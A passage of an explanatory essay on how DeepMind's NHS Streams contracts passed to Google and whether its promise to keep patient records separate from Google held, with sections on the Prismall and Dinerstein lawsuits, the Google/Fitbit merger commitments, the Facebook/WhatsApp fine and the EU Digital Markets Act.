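| Moorfields Eye Hospital | Research on eye scans | Transferred its agreement |
| University College London Hospitals | Research on planning radiotherapy | Transferred its agreement |

Yeovil had agreed a five-year partnership, according to DeepMind's *Bringing Streams to Yeovil District Hospital NHS Foundation Trust*. Yeovil explained that after working with the team it had found Streams "not necessary for our organisation at the current time". Silicon UK's *Google Completes Integration of DeepMind Health* specified that Yeovil's reasons had nothing to do with privacy. In a comment under the Digital Health story, someone who claimed to have been Yeovil's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person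 responsible for patient confidentiality, congratulated the hospital on protecting that confidentiality. Yeovil had not given that reason, and it had agreed to remain an "anchor partner" of Google Health, a label also used in the Royal Free's 2016 memorandum.

Accounts of Taunton's use of Streams conflict. In September 2019, DeepMind named the trust among the Streams partnerships it looked forward to continuing. Telecare Aware's *Another Google termination*, written in 2021, implied that the trusts had kept using the app until that year. But Taunton had run a pilot in 2018 and then stopped, as Digital Health reported. It still agreed to make Google its contractor. David Shannon, its director of strategic development, said that it had "transferred or 'novated'" the agreement after careful consideration because the contract had two years to run.

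Both hospitals that relied on Streams signed, and the only hospital to decline had decided it did not need the app. It would be unfair to conclude that the two signed under pressure, because both said they had considered the decision carefully and they may simply have liked the app. But no hospital that depended on Streams refused, so it is unknown what would have happened if one had.

The restructuring took ten months, and Fierce Biotech's *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google* attributed the delay partly to renegotiating agreements with the trusts. King wrote that Google had given its partners time to ask questions and choose whether to continue. The hospitals' consent was therefore a legal hurdle, although only one hospital chose to leave.

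### Whether the promise held

The transfer affected each of the four readings of the promise differently.

DeepMind had promised that nobody would join patient records to Google accounts, and no public evidence shows that anyone did, before or after the transfer. Imperial said that Google Health could access and use the data only to provide Streams. The companies told the High Court that they had used the Royal Free's records only for the app. Google also had little to gain from secretly matching kidney patients to their Gmail addresses, and would have faced serious legal trouble if caught. On this reading, the promise seems to have held.

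There is less evidence for the years after September 2019. The review panel's finding that DeepMind did not share data with Google dates from 2017, and Linklaters reported in 2018. After the transfer there was no panel, and the hospitals had announced no new outside audit.

DeepMind promised that Google would not use the records in its products, and whether that promise was kept depends on whether Streams counts as one. Once Google Health ran the app, Streams was a Google product, and it could not work without patient records. The published promise covered "Google accounts, products or services" and had no exception for health apps, so on its ordinary meaning Google broke it in September 2019. DeepMind could reply that it meant Google's other products, such as search and advertising, though it wrote the promise and had plenty of time to add the word "other". There is no evidence that the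 records went into any of those other products.

DeepMind's promise could mean that the records would never sit on Google's infrastructure. In September 2019 the Royal Free announced that it would move Streams to Google Cloud Platform, Google's commercial cloud service, but did not say when the records would move. It said the change would improve resilience and let it extend the app to Barnet Hospital. Ten months earlier it had reassured patients that all Streams data was in a UK data centre that had passed NHS audits. If the promise was about infrastructure, a move to Google's cloud clearly breaks it. The move might well have improved security, since Google is very good at running data centres, but the promise was not about security.

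If patients took the promise to mean that no Google company would hold or handle their records, it was untrue from the start, because Google UK had signed the 2015 agreement. It came closer to being true in November 2016, when the Royal Free contracted with DeepMind itself, but became untrue again in September 2019. On this reading, the promise was accurate for less than three years at best.

The contracts best protected one reading of DeepMind's pledge, that a company could use the patient records only in limited ways. That reading survived because the limit still applied when Google took over.

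### A breach of trust, or a change of supplier

Julia Powles, the legal scholar who had criticised the original deal, was the most outspoken opponent of the transfer. On the day of the announcement she wrote that DeepMind had "repeatedly, unconditionally promised" never to connect people's health data to Google, and called the news "trust demolition". She told The Verge that treating the matter as semantics was "a sleight of hand", that the whole app was now a Google product, and that this was "an atrocious breach of trust".

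DeepMind's spokesperson answered that all patient data remained under its partners' strict control and that the hospitals decided how to use it. Contracts and data protection law still applied, the spokesperson said, and "The move to Google does not affect this". King also wrote in a statement to Gizmodo that the data belonged to the NHS partners and that his team processed it on their instructions, "nothing more" (*Privacy Advocates Raise Alarm Over Google's Takeover of AI Health App*).

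Everything in that reply seems to have been true, but the same ordinary safeguards would have applied to any company processing the data under a lawful contract. In 2016 DeepMind had also promised to keep patient data separate from Google, because people were uneasy about that company in particular. The 2018 reply did not explain what had happened to that promise.

The reply also relied on the hospitals to protect patients, and the Royal Free's record was poor. ITPro's opinion piece *Handing NHS data over to Google really isn't a healthy move* argued that the hospital had shown itself "wholly unreliable" at controlling the data and asked why anyone should expect better now. The question was fair in November 2018, but a little less so by the time the contracts moved, because the ICO had by then accepted that the hospital had corrected its failings. The piece also predicted that American companies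 would mine the NHS's data "to the moon", but in this case Google closed the app instead.

Powles overstated two things. She told The Verge that DeepMind had said it would never connect *Streams* with Google, but its published promises were about patient data. The difference is small in practice, because the app was useless without the data, but it gave DeepMind room to argue. She also told Gizmodo that the move was a "brazen deception", which suggests that DeepMind had intended to mislead people, although in 2017 she and Hal Hodson had written that they saw no reason to doubt its sincerity. Suleyman may well have meant what he wrote in 2016 and later been unable or unwilling to keep to it. In that case DeepMind broke its promise but did not lie when it made it, though the patients were no better off.

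Sam Smith said that DeepMind and Suleyman had been adamant that they would not give data to Google, but "that didn't cover Alphabet giving all of DeepMind Health to Google". The people who made the promise could control what their own team did with the records, but they did not own the company and could not stop Alphabet from moving the team.

Carissa Véliz, a digital ethics researcher at Oxford, told the *Telegraph* that the public had only DeepMind's word that it was independent of Alphabet. She was right about the separation from Google but too pessimistic about the use of the data, which the contracts restricted and a law firm had checked.

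### The end of Streams

Google ran Streams for less than two years before deciding to close it. Imperial stopped using the app at the end of July 2021, and news of the wider closure came in late August, as Google was reorganising its health division. David Feinberg, whose arrival Hassabis, Suleyman and King had welcomed in 2018, was leaving to run Cerner, an electronic health records company. Google was splitting up his division and had already moved more than 130 of its health staff to search and Fitbit, as Olsen reported. Google said its decision to close Streams came before the reorganisation.

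By then every Streams contract except the Royal Free's had expired, according to Telecare Aware. The planned AI assistant never appeared. Google concentrated on Care Studio, a tool it was piloting in American hospitals to help clinicians search patient records. The experience of running Streams may well have helped the staff who worked on it, but no evidence shows that Google used NHS records.

Care Studio's predecessor, Project Nightingale, gave Google access to 10 million identifiable patient records from Ascension, an American hospital chain, without the knowledge of patients or doctors, according to Telecare Aware. This became public in 2019, the year the NHS contracts moved to Google. As in the 2016 dispute over the Royal Free, a hospital group had decided to share the records and patients found out from journalists.

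Neither Olsen nor Telecare Aware reported what happened to the British records when the contracts ended. Imperial told patients only that it had stopped using the app. The GDPR's rules for processors required Google to delete or return the records, a legal duty that is stronger than a promise. Google could lawfully have kept processing the Royal Free's records until that trust, the last to use Streams, stopped using it.

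Google presumably deleted the data, since it had closed the product and had no lawful use for the records. But the case began with public concern about where the records had gone, and an assumption does not adequately address that concern. A hospital could easily have settled the matter by publishing written confirmation that Google had deleted them.

### DeepMind's own independence

While Streams was moving to Google, DeepMind was seeking more autonomy from the company. In May 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's senior managers had spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure, possibly one used by non-profit groups. The founders thought that a single company should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. According to the newspaper, DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had called off the talks.

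Suleyman's 2016 assurance that DeepMind "operates autonomously from Google" may have been accurate day to day. But if DeepMind's managers were asking for legal independence, as reported, they presumably knew that they did not have it. Google allowed DeepMind its autonomy and could withdraw it.

Suleyman left DeepMind for a job at Google at the end of 2019. Julian Huppert, who chaired the review panel, had worried about what Suleyman's departure would mean for DeepMind's independence, but the Streams contracts moved to Google a few months before Suleyman did.

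In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Streams had already gone, so the merger did not affect the NHS records, but it shows that a hospital would have gained little in the long run by refusing to sign in 2019. If Yeovil had wanted the app, kept its contract with DeepMind and later renewed it, its supplier would have become part of Google's main AI operation in 2023. If the same legal company had remained the contractor, Google would not have needed a novation, so Yeovil would have had no new contract to refuse.

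## Whether patients can enforce the promise in court

Andrew Prismall, a patient of the Royal Free Hospital, sued Google and DeepMind twice on behalf of about 1.6 million people, but neither claim succeeded. The claims concerned how the companies obtained the hospital's records in 2015 and what they did with them before Streams went live in February 2017. No English court appears to have ruled on DeepMind's promise about Google or the 2019 transfer of the contracts, which were not part of either claim. Patients who sued over the promise would still face most of the obstacles that defeated Prismall.

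### One claim for 1.6 million people

A privacy lawsuit can easily cost more than a patient could hope to win, so few people would sue alone. English law has an old procedure that can help, the representative action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone who has "the same interest" in the claim. The others do not have to join or even know about the case, but the result normally binds them. Courts can also manage many claims as a group, but then each person has to sign up, which is rarely worth the cost when a claim is worth a few hundred pounds. Parliament has created a modern class action only in the Competition Appeal Tribunal.

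Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, tried to bring a representative action against Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users. He alleged that Google had secretly tracked their browsing and sold the data. To avoid assessing each person's damages separately, he claimed the same sum for everyone for "loss of control" of their data. His lawyers suggested £750 each, or more than £3 billion in total.

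In November 2021 the Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Lloyd v Google*. The Data Protection Act 1998 allowed compensation only for financial loss, injury or distress, and each user would have had to prove such harm separately. The court added that Lloyd would have failed even if loss of control had counted. His class included people who had visited one relevant website once and had seen no targeted adverts, and their claims were too trivial for compensation.

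Prismall had brought his first claim, under the same Act, on 28 September 2021 and dropped it in January 2022. On 28 April 2022 he brought a second claim, for misuse of private information, a civil wrong that judges developed from the right to a private life. The courts had already awarded damages for loss of control to victims of phone hacking by the Mirror newspapers, so this claim avoided the Supreme Court's first objection.

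To succeed, a claimant must first show a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, and trivial information does not create one. The court then weighs that expectation against the defendant's reasons for using the information.

### The weakest patient in the class

In May 2023 the High Court struck out the claim in *Prismall v Google UK* without a trial (Williams, 2023). Prismall's barrister had accepted that every member of the class needed a realistic claim and that a representative action could not take individual circumstances into account, and had asked only for the minimum that every patient deserved. The judge therefore had to work out the weakest claim that any member of the class might have.

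The judge relied on evidence from Cían Hughes, the doctor who helped develop Streams. He said that people often registered at the emergency department and left before anyone saw them. The hospital's system would still send DeepMind a message recording the visit. Some patients had also made their treatment public.

Compare two invented patients, the second of whom closely matches the judge's minimum:

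| | Amina | Brian |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the hospital | Frequent visits for chronic kidney disease | One visit to the emergency department, left unseen |
| Records sent to DeepMind | Address, diagnoses, years of blood results, clinicians' notes | Name, part of an address, the word "unwell" |
| Already public | Nothing | Everything, because he posted about it online |
| Effect on the patient | Distress on learning of the transfer | None |

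Amina would have a respectable claim if she sued alone. Brian would not, because the hospital sent only a few bland facts about him that he had already published. If one person sues on behalf of both, the court must ignore everything that makes Amina's case stronger than Brian's.

Suppose a court would award Amina £3,000 and Brian nothing. If all 1.6 million patients must receive the same sum, none can receive more than Brian would, so the total is zero. If Brian's claim were worth £50, the total would be £80 million.

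Most patients were probably much more like Amina than Brian, since the Linklaters audit found an average of more than 100 messages per patient. Williams held that this did not help the claim, because an average does not show how strong the weakest member's case is. The number of people involved did not help either. As a result, the more indiscriminately a hospital hands over records, the more likely the class is to include someone like Brian, and the harder it becomes for everyone to sue together.

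Prismall's main answer was that all information generated by a patient's dealings with a doctor or hospital is private, even if it is trivial or other people already know it. The judge disagreed, reasoning that if someone tweets about a broken ankle on the way to hospital, the fact does not become private when a receptionist types it into a record. She also worried that, under Prismall's rule, a hospital would infringe a patient's rights whenever it sent a bland letter to the wrong address.

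The judge did not find that the transfer was lawful. She thought there was a realistic argument that sending the records about 16 months before the app went live was not direct care. But she disagreed with Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, about testing, and held that opening the records of 200–300 kidney patients to check the app was direct care. She relied on the companies' own evidence, which Prismall could not contradict before a trial.

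Prismall asked for a chance to narrow the class, and the judge refused. Excluding patients who had died before the transfer would have been easy, but excluding everyone who had posted about a hospital visit would have been very hard, because his lawyers did not know who most of the patients were.

### What the appeal left open

In December 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld her decision. Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024) said in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* that people normally have a reasonable expectation of privacy in identifiable medical notes, and that a patient who publishes one detail does not lose it for the rest. The claim still failed because it required every patient it covered to have a viable case, and what is normally true of patients did not establish that for all of them.

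The judges also disliked one of Google's arguments. To show that some patients had given up their privacy, its barrister had cited two newspaper interviews, one with a new mother whom Streams had helped and one in which Prismall discussed his liver transplant to encourage football fans to become organ donors. They called this reliance on altruism "not an attractive one", given that Google had taken patients' data "for its own commercial purposes" without asking them. The phrase about commercial purposes goes further than the evidence, since nobody has shown that the companies used the records for anything but Streams.

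The judges noted three other routes that Prismall had not taken:

- **Suing individually.** Both sides accepted that individual patients might have valid claims if they were not too late.
- **A smaller class.** The High Court's reasoning did not seem to cover patients in the hospital's X-ray system or those whose GPs had sent in blood samples. The judges asked Prismall's barrister whether he wanted to continue for them alone, and he did not ask to. Google's barrister suggested that so small a class would not be worth the cost.
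- **A claim in two stages.** A representative could first ask a court to declare that the companies had acted unlawfully, and individuals could then claim their own damages. The first stage brings in no money, which makes it unattractive to a commercial funder like the one behind Prismall's case.

The two-stage route became less promising in January 2025, when the Court of Appeal refused to let Wirral Council use it on behalf of investors in the drug company Indivior. The court held that the trial judge was entitled to prefer ordinary claims in which each investor came forward.

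Sharp and colleagues warned that another representative claim of this kind would be "very difficult to bring". Barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, in *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025), thought that the ruling had probably ended such claims across information law. That may be slightly too strong, because both sides had agreed that every member of the represented class needed a viable claim, so the point was not argued. But a funder would take a considerable risk by paying to argue it.

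Most individual claims would now also be too late, because the usual limit is six years. Prismall issued his first claim one day short of six years after the hospital signed its agreement with Google UK, and his second one day short of six years after *New Scientist* revealed the deal, presumably to meet this limit. A claim about the transfer of September 2019 would normally have expired in September 2025.

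### A contract that kept Google from identifying patients

An American lawsuit came closer to testing a promise about Google. In 2017 the University of Chicago and its hospital began working with Google on software to predict patients' future health, according to Pallmeyer in *Dinerstein v. Google and University of Chicago*. The hospital supplied the records of all its adult patients from January 2010 to June 2016, with names removed but dates of treatment left in. Justia's *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023) reports that the agreement limited Google to particular research and barred it from trying to identify anyone.

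Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015, sued both organisations on behalf of all the patients. He feared that Google could identify them by matching the dates with location data from their phones. Unlike the Royal Free's patients, he also had paperwork from his own hospital. He argued that his admission documents promised to protect his privacy, and that he would not have agreed to treatment there without them (Colorado Lawyer, 2024).

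He lost in the trial court in 2020. In the Seventh Circuit's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023), the appeal judges also ruled against him but on a different ground, called standing. The US Constitution lets federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury or is about to. The judges gave these reasons for finding none:

- Breaking a contract is a legal wrong, but without some real-world harm it is not a concrete injury.
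- Dinerstein had not lost money. Google and the university might have gained from his records, but that was not a loss to him.
- The risk that Google would identify him was speculative, because it had agreed not to and there was no sign that it had tried.

The last reason is a little perverse, because the hospital had negotiated the ban to protect its patients, and the ban then helped defeat a patient's lawsuit. The judges were not unreasonable, since a contractual ban does make misuse less likely. But it means that a patient may have to wait to sue until Google breaks the contract, which would be hard for a patient to discover.

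The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023), called the decision "a major win for privacy compliance officers". Garmisa (2024) reported that federal judges in New York and Washington, DC, had disagreed with it, finding that a broken contract is enough of an injury to sue.

The ruling would not stop a patient in England, where anyone who proves a breach of their own contract can win at least a nominal sum. An English patient's difficulty is that the hospital, not the patient, is party to the contract.

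### What a claim based on the promise would need

Patients had no contract with DeepMind, and its public statements probably did not create one. People who use Google's own products are in a better position because they have an agreement with the company, but even they have had mixed results in American courts. In 2022, a judge rejected the idea that users had made a contract with Google by choosing its privacy settings (Inside Class Actions, *Court Grants Dismissal of Wiretapping and Contract Claims*, 2022). The following year, another judge let users who had browsed in private mode continue with a contract claim (*Order Denying Google's Motion for Summary Judgment*).

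The outcome of these cases can depend on how a company defines its terms. Android phone users sued Google, saying it had not disclosed in its privacy policy that it collected data about their use of other companies' apps. They lost because the policy defined Google's "services" to include Android itself, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Data Privacy Claims* (2024). DeepMind's promise also used the word "services" but never defined it, so a court would have to ask what ordinary readers understood. The appeal judges did this in *Calhoun v. Google, LLC* (2024), when they revived a claim by Chrome users after a lower court had found that they consented to Google's data collection.

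American users have since won a large award without relying on a contract. In September 2025 the jury in *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* awarded about $425 million for invasion of privacy to some 98 million people whose data Google had collected after they switched off a tracking setting. This came to a little over $4 each. They had all switched off the same kind of setting, so they had much more in common than the Royal Free's patients.

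**Misrepresentation** is a false statement that leads someone to act to their detriment. A promise is false if the speaker never meant to keep it, but not merely because they later break it. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors said they were borrowing money to improve their business when they really wanted it to pay debts. The investor won, and one judge said that a man's state of mind is a fact.

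Patients would need evidence that DeepMind was insincere in 2016, and even its critics Powles and Hodson doubted that it was. They would also need to have relied on the promise. The strongest claim would come from someone who was about to opt out of Streams but changed their mind after reading DeepMind's assurance. Even that person would have lost no money, and a claim of this kind usually requires a financial loss.

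UK consumer law bars businesses from misleading consumers, and since 2014 it has let consumers claim some remedies themselves. But only those who made a contract with the business or paid it can claim, and NHS patients did neither with DeepMind. Legislation that took effect in April 2025 kept this requirement. Its main change was to let the Competition and Markets Authority, the consumer regulator, fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In the United States, too, regulators do much of the enforcement against broken privacy promises.

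To win compensation under data protection law, a patient must show that someone broke that law and that this caused damage. Damage has become easier to show. In *Farley v Paymaster*, police officers sued after a pension administrator posted their annual statements to old addresses. The Court of Appeal held in August 2025 that such claims have no minimum level of seriousness and that the officers did not have to prove that anyone had opened the letters. Fear of misuse could be enough if it was well founded.

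That ruling would help Amina much more than Brian. Each patient would still have to prove their own damage, so the ruling does not revive mass claims like Prismall's. Patients would also have to show a breach of the law, most plausibly of the hospital's duty to use their data fairly.

Imperial's patients have a better argument than the Royal Free's. Imperial itself had told them that nobody could combine their data with Google's services, and in 2019 it agreed that Google would run the app, Streams. A patient could argue that Streams had become a Google service and that Imperial had misled them. Imperial could answer that the data stayed within Streams. Even if the patient won, the NHS would pay the damages and Google might pay nothing.

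The promise would help a patient most in an individual claim for misuse of private information, which, like Caldicott's test for breach of confidence, depends on what the patient could reasonably expect. If Google had matched a named patient's kidney results to their Gmail account, that patient could have cited the promise and would probably have won. A claim over the 2019 change of contractor looks weak, because the hospital had announced the transfer and the app was providing direct care.

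### Whether to leave it to regulators and hospitals

There is a good case for keeping these disputes out of court. In 2017 the Information Commissioner ruled on all 1.6 million records at once, without having to check which patients had posted about their own health. A hospital can inspect a contractor's logs and end the contract, whereas patients rarely know what a contractor is doing. Damages of a few pounds each would do little for patients, and much of the money would go to lawyers and funders. Hospitals might also refuse useful software if every mistake could lead to a claim on behalf of a million people.

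But regulators and hospitals can enforce only the law and their own contracts. The ICO had no power to hold DeepMind to a press statement, and the hospitals that could have vetoed the transfer to Google agreed to it. The ICO's response to the original breach was also mild. In its *Google DeepMind and class action lawsuit*, a staff member who worked on the case said it had shown "the need for more guidance".

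Lawsuits can also bring out facts that regulators do not publish. To get Prismall's claim struck out, the companies had to file witness statements, which made public how much old data the hospital had sent, how DeepMind had tested the app, and when it had deleted records. A trial might also have established when the companies gave up their wider plans for the data.

The law firm Hausfeld, in *Prismall v Google*, argues for extending the competition tribunal's class actions to data protection. In 2021 the government considered a related idea, letting non-profit groups sue on behalf of people who had not asked them to, and decided against it. A competition-style class action would have helped Prismall, because the tribunal can award damages to a whole class without assessing each member's loss. It would not have helped patients enforce the promise about Google, because they would still have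 needed to show that DeepMind or Google broke a law by moving the records.

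## Promises made binding as merger conditions

Large takeovers often need approval from competition regulators, who can make the buyer's promises a condition of that approval. Because the buyer wants the deal to go through, a regulator has far more bargaining power at that point than a patient or a hospital has afterwards. Google went through such a review when it bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, and its promise about Fitbit users' health data became a commitment that the European Commission can enforce with very large fines.

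### From a blog post to a commitment

Google announced its purchase of Fitbit in November 2019, two months after it took over most of DeepMind's NHS contracts. In the announcement, *Helping more people with wearables*, Google promised that "Fitbit health and wellness data will not be used for Google ads." At that point the promise was no more legally binding than DeepMind's statements about patient records.

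Google already dominated search advertising, and the European Commission worried that data on people's hearts, sleep and exercise would help it personalise adverts in ways its rivals could not match. Google offered commitments to address this, and the Commission cleared its purchase of Fitbit on 17 December 2020. *Case M.9660* (2020) contains the decision and 19 pages of commitments, plus annexes. About half of the 19 pages are definitions, whereas DeepMind never defined "patient data" or "connected".

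The commitments cover two kinds of data. "Measured body data" is information about a person's body, fitness, nutrition or wellness that comes from a Fitbit or Google wearable or scale, or that the user types into the app. "Health and fitness activity location data" is mainly the route the app records during a run or a ride. Both include data Google derives from the raw readings.

Google may not use either kind of data for any present or future service that sells, places or measures search or display advertising. It also may not deliberately send body data to another company to get it back for advertising.

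Suppose a woman in Lyon wears a Fitbit on a bike ride while she recovers from heart surgery. Under the commitments, Google cannot use for advertising her pulse, the route in the Fitbit app, or a guess based on them that she has a heart condition. But if Google Maps is open on her phone, it may record the same route, and the commitments do not cover location data that other apps collect. If she searches for cardiac clinics that evening, they do not cover her search either. Google could learn much the same things about her from Maps and Search, and only privacy law and its own advertising policies would limit what it did with them.

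### How Google has to separate the data

Google does not need separate machines for the data. It must keep it in a restricted "virtual storage environment" inside its own systems, apart from any dataset its advertising services can use. The controls work as follows:

- Google must review and approve each employee who gets access. It records the person's name, role and reason, and confirms that they are not in a reporting line related to advertising.
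- A Google service that wants the data, such as Assistant, must first submit a plan for where it will hold the data and when it will delete it.
- Google must log each person's access and keep a list of the services that have it, so that an outsider can compare the logs with the approvals.

Google must also ask each user whether its other services, such as Search, Maps and YouTube, may use their body data. This choice does not cover the location data or services mainly concerned with health. Google's staff may use both kinds of data for research and product development as long as the work is unrelated to advertising.

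### The monitoring trustee

A monitoring trustee is an independent firm that checks whether a company is keeping its commitments to a regulator. Google proposed and pays the trustee, but the European Commission had to approve it. According to the Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660*, the Commission approved the London branch of ING Bank on 13 January 2021, the day before the deal closed. The commitments require the bank to appoint a technical expert, at Google's expense, for work such as inspecting access logs.

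The trustee audits Google every six months, reports to the Commission after each period, and must report promptly if it has reasonable grounds to think Google has broken a commitment. It must also assess how Google generates the logs, so it can look for unrecorded access, which DeepMind's plan for a tamper-evident record did not address.

DeepMind's review panel could talk to the press but could not find out what Alphabet was planning. The Fitbit trustee has a right of access to any Google records, staff and sites it reasonably needs, but it must keep confidential information from everyone except the Commission, its own expert and the Irish data protection regulator. The public therefore has to take the results on trust. No trustee report on Fitbit appears to be public, nor does any finding that Google broke the commitments.

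### Term, territory and penalties

The commitments last for ten years, until December 2030. During the final year, the Commission can extend the advertising ban and the separation rules by up to ten more years if it can justify doing so. It cannot extend the user's choice about Search, Maps and other services beyond 2030. Google can ask the Commission to waive or change a commitment in exceptional circumstances.

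The advertising ban protects only users in the European Economic Area (EEA), which the commitments define to include the UK. Visitors gain protection after their internet address has been in the area for more than 30 consecutive days. When Google completed the purchase, it wrote that it would implement the commitments "globally". For users in the United States or Australia, that is again only a company's public statement, with no trustee to monitor it and no European fine for breaking it.

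The Commission made the advertising rules a condition of its approval, so if Google breaks them, the approval no longer applies and the Commission could in principle order Google to undo the purchase. The rules on the trustee are obligations, a slightly weaker category, and breaking them allows the Commission to revoke its approval. Either kind of breach can lead to daily penalties until the company complies and a fine of up to 10% of the group's worldwide turnover, which would be about $35 billion on Alphabet's 2024 revenue.

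The fine is a more believable threat than undoing the merger, because Google has absorbed Fitbit's app and accounts into its own, and separating them would be painful for everyone, including users.

### The case that the conditions were too weak

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) received almost the same offer and refused it in December 2020. Its chair, Rod Sims, said the ACCC was not satisfied that such a long-term undertaking "could be effectively monitored and enforced in Australia". The rejected draft had the same advertising ban, technical separation and ten-year term, and was slightly more generous on extension, which it left to the regulator's "full discretion".

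Sims conceded that only a small share of either company's business was in Australia, and a small regulator would probably find it hard to check on engineers in California. Despite the refusal, Google completed the deal on 14 January 2021, before the Australian review had finished. Fortune (2021) reported that the US Justice Department had not finished its investigation either. The ACCC's *Google LLC proposed acquisition of Fitbit Inc* shows that the case became an enforcement investigation the next day, and the register has no later entry. Australian users were left with Google's voluntary assurance but no undertaking that their regulator could enforce in court. The ACCC kept its freedom to challenge the merger, which it might have lost by accepting the offer.

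European critics had similar doubts about monitoring. Agustín Reyna of the consumer organisation BEUC told the Robotics Law Journal (2021) that the separation procedures were extraordinarily complex and that leaving them in Google's hands was "simply too risky". This was a fair worry about a new kind of remedy. *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance*, by the Royal Free's auditor Linklaters, describes the separation as an innovative "data silo" remedy.

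Other critics thought the Commission had focused on the wrong problem. The economist Tomaso Duso (2020), in *Green light for Fitbit takeover by Google is regrettable*, called the approval an extremely bad signal and endorsed warnings that it could harm consumers in health insurance and medical services. The ACCC (2020) had also feared that Google would remove a future competitor in data-dependent health services. A ban on advertising addresses neither problem. Wolters Kluwer's *Google/Fitbit* argued that the Commission should have looked at Google's phones, watches, apps and adverts together as one ecosystem.

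The objection about scope looks stronger than the one about monitoring. A trustee with a technical expert can probably tell whether advertising systems are reading a database, but monitoring won't stop Google from doing what the commitments allow.

### What happened to Fitbit accounts

Google has since moved Fitbit's users onto Google accounts. It began warning them in 2022, and heise's *Google postpones Google account requirement for Fitbit users again* reports that Google moved the final deadline from early 2025 to February 2026 and then to 19 May 2026. After that date, people could no longer use Fitbit with a Fitbit account. Until Google began deleting the remaining data on 15 July, they could download their data, delete it, or transfer it to a Google account, a move Google warned they could not undo.

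Google also renamed the app Google Health. In September 2026 it removed the option to log in with a Fitbit account (Kerns, 2026, *Google Health no longer lets users log in with Fitbit*). In October it started blocking the old versions of the app that some people still used (Keverenge, 2026, *The classic Fitbit app is finally dead*).

None of this obviously breaks the commitments, which provide for users moving and require Google to put migrated data in the restricted store. Google's *FAQs on privacy* (2026) notes the app's new name and says of the advertising promise that "we continue to keep this commitment". That promise has held up much better than DeepMind's, surviving a takeover, a rebranding and the end of the Fitbit account.

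Google can still do a lot with the data. According to the same FAQ:

- An optional AI coach, built with Gemini, can use everything in a person's health account, including data on their menstrual cycle. Subscribers can add their medical records.
- Google trains its AI on users' conversations with the coach only if they separately agree to take part in research, and it first removes details that directly identify them.
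- Users can share their health data with other Google services, whose own terms then apply. If they later leave Google Health, the other services do not automatically delete their copies.
- Google personalises some promotions for its own products according to how people use their devices.

The last of these is close to advertising in the ordinary sense. An email offering a new watch to a keen runner is probably allowed, because the commitments ban the use of data in Google's search and display advertising services but contain nothing about its marketing emails.

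Comparing the commitments with the four readings of DeepMind's promise shows how much narrower they are:

| What DeepMind's promise could mean | What the commitments do for Fitbit users in Europe |
|---|---|
| Nobody joins the data to Google accounts | Google may do this, and now requires it |
| Google does not use the data in its products | No use in advertising; a choice about most other services until 2030; free use in health products |
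| The data never sits on Google's infrastructure | Google may store it there, with restricted access |
| No Google company holds the data | Google holds it |

As a condition of its merger with Fitbit, Google agreed to a narrower promise than the one DeepMind had made, and has apparently kept it. Perhaps Google would never have accepted DeepMind's version as a binding condition, since it could hardly have run Fitbit under those terms.

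The commitments also do not cover ordinary privacy disputes. In August 2023 the campaign group noyb complained to three data protection authorities that Fitbit was forcing new users to agree to transfers of their data outside the EU. The trustee had no role in that dispute, because the commitments do not restrict where Google stores the data.

### Facebook and WhatsApp

When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp, the European Commission relied on a company statement without making it a condition of the merger. Facebook announced the $19 billion deal in February 2014, and WhatsApp assured its users that nothing would change for them. WhatsApp's revenue was too low for the deal to meet the EU's thresholds for review, but three member states could have reviewed it separately, so Facebook asked the Commission to review it instead.

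One question was whether Facebook could combine its own user data with WhatsApp's. WhatsApp identified people by phone number, and Facebook by Facebook account. Facebook told the Commission, in its notification and again in reply to a request for information, that it could not reliably match the two automatically. The Commission approved the deal in October 2014 without conditions.

In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, which could use them to suggest friends and improve its adverts. The Commission concluded that automatic matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known it. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, or €55 million for each of the two incorrect answers. Facebook said the errors were unintentional.

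The Commission fined Facebook in 2017 for what the company had told it in 2014 about its ability to link accounts. Linking the accounts in 2016 did not break any merger rule, because the Commission had not made separation a condition. If Facebook had said only that it had no plans to link the accounts, and had meant it, the Commission would have had no grounds for the fine. A misrepresentation claim against DeepMind would run into the same distinction between a statement of present fact and a statement of intention.

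The Commission could have withdrawn its approval if it had based the approval on the false information, but it decided that it had not. In 2014 it had also considered what would happen if Facebook did match the accounts, and had concluded that plenty of valuable advertising data would still be available to Facebook's rivals. Unfortunately, this caution meant that Facebook's false answer had not affected the result, so the Commission could not withdraw the approval on that ground.

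A fine of this size, well under 1% of the price of WhatsApp, is unlikely to deter anyone. The maximum fine for giving incorrect information is 1% of annual turnover for each offence, a tenth of the maximum for breaking a condition.

Data protection regulators did more to restrict the linking itself. After pressure from the ICO, Facebook paused its use of British WhatsApp users' data in November 2016. In March 2018 WhatsApp signed an undertaking not to share British users' personal data with Facebook until it could do so in compliance with the GDPR.

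### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since March 2024, restricts how they combine data even when there is no merger. The Commission designates companies such as Alphabet and Meta as "gatekeepers" and lists their "core platform services". Alphabet's include Search, Maps, YouTube, Android and Chrome, and Meta's include Facebook and WhatsApp.

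Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a user's consent before it can do any of the following:

- process personal data from other companies' websites and apps that use its core services, in order to provide advertising
- combine personal data from a core service with data from any of its other services, or from other companies' services
- use personal data from a core service in its other, separate services, or the reverse
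- sign people in to its other services in order to combine their data

The user must have a real choice, and if the user refuses, the gatekeeper cannot ask again for the same purpose within a year. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences. Facebook would have to ask each user first to lawfully repeat its 2016 move in the EU today.

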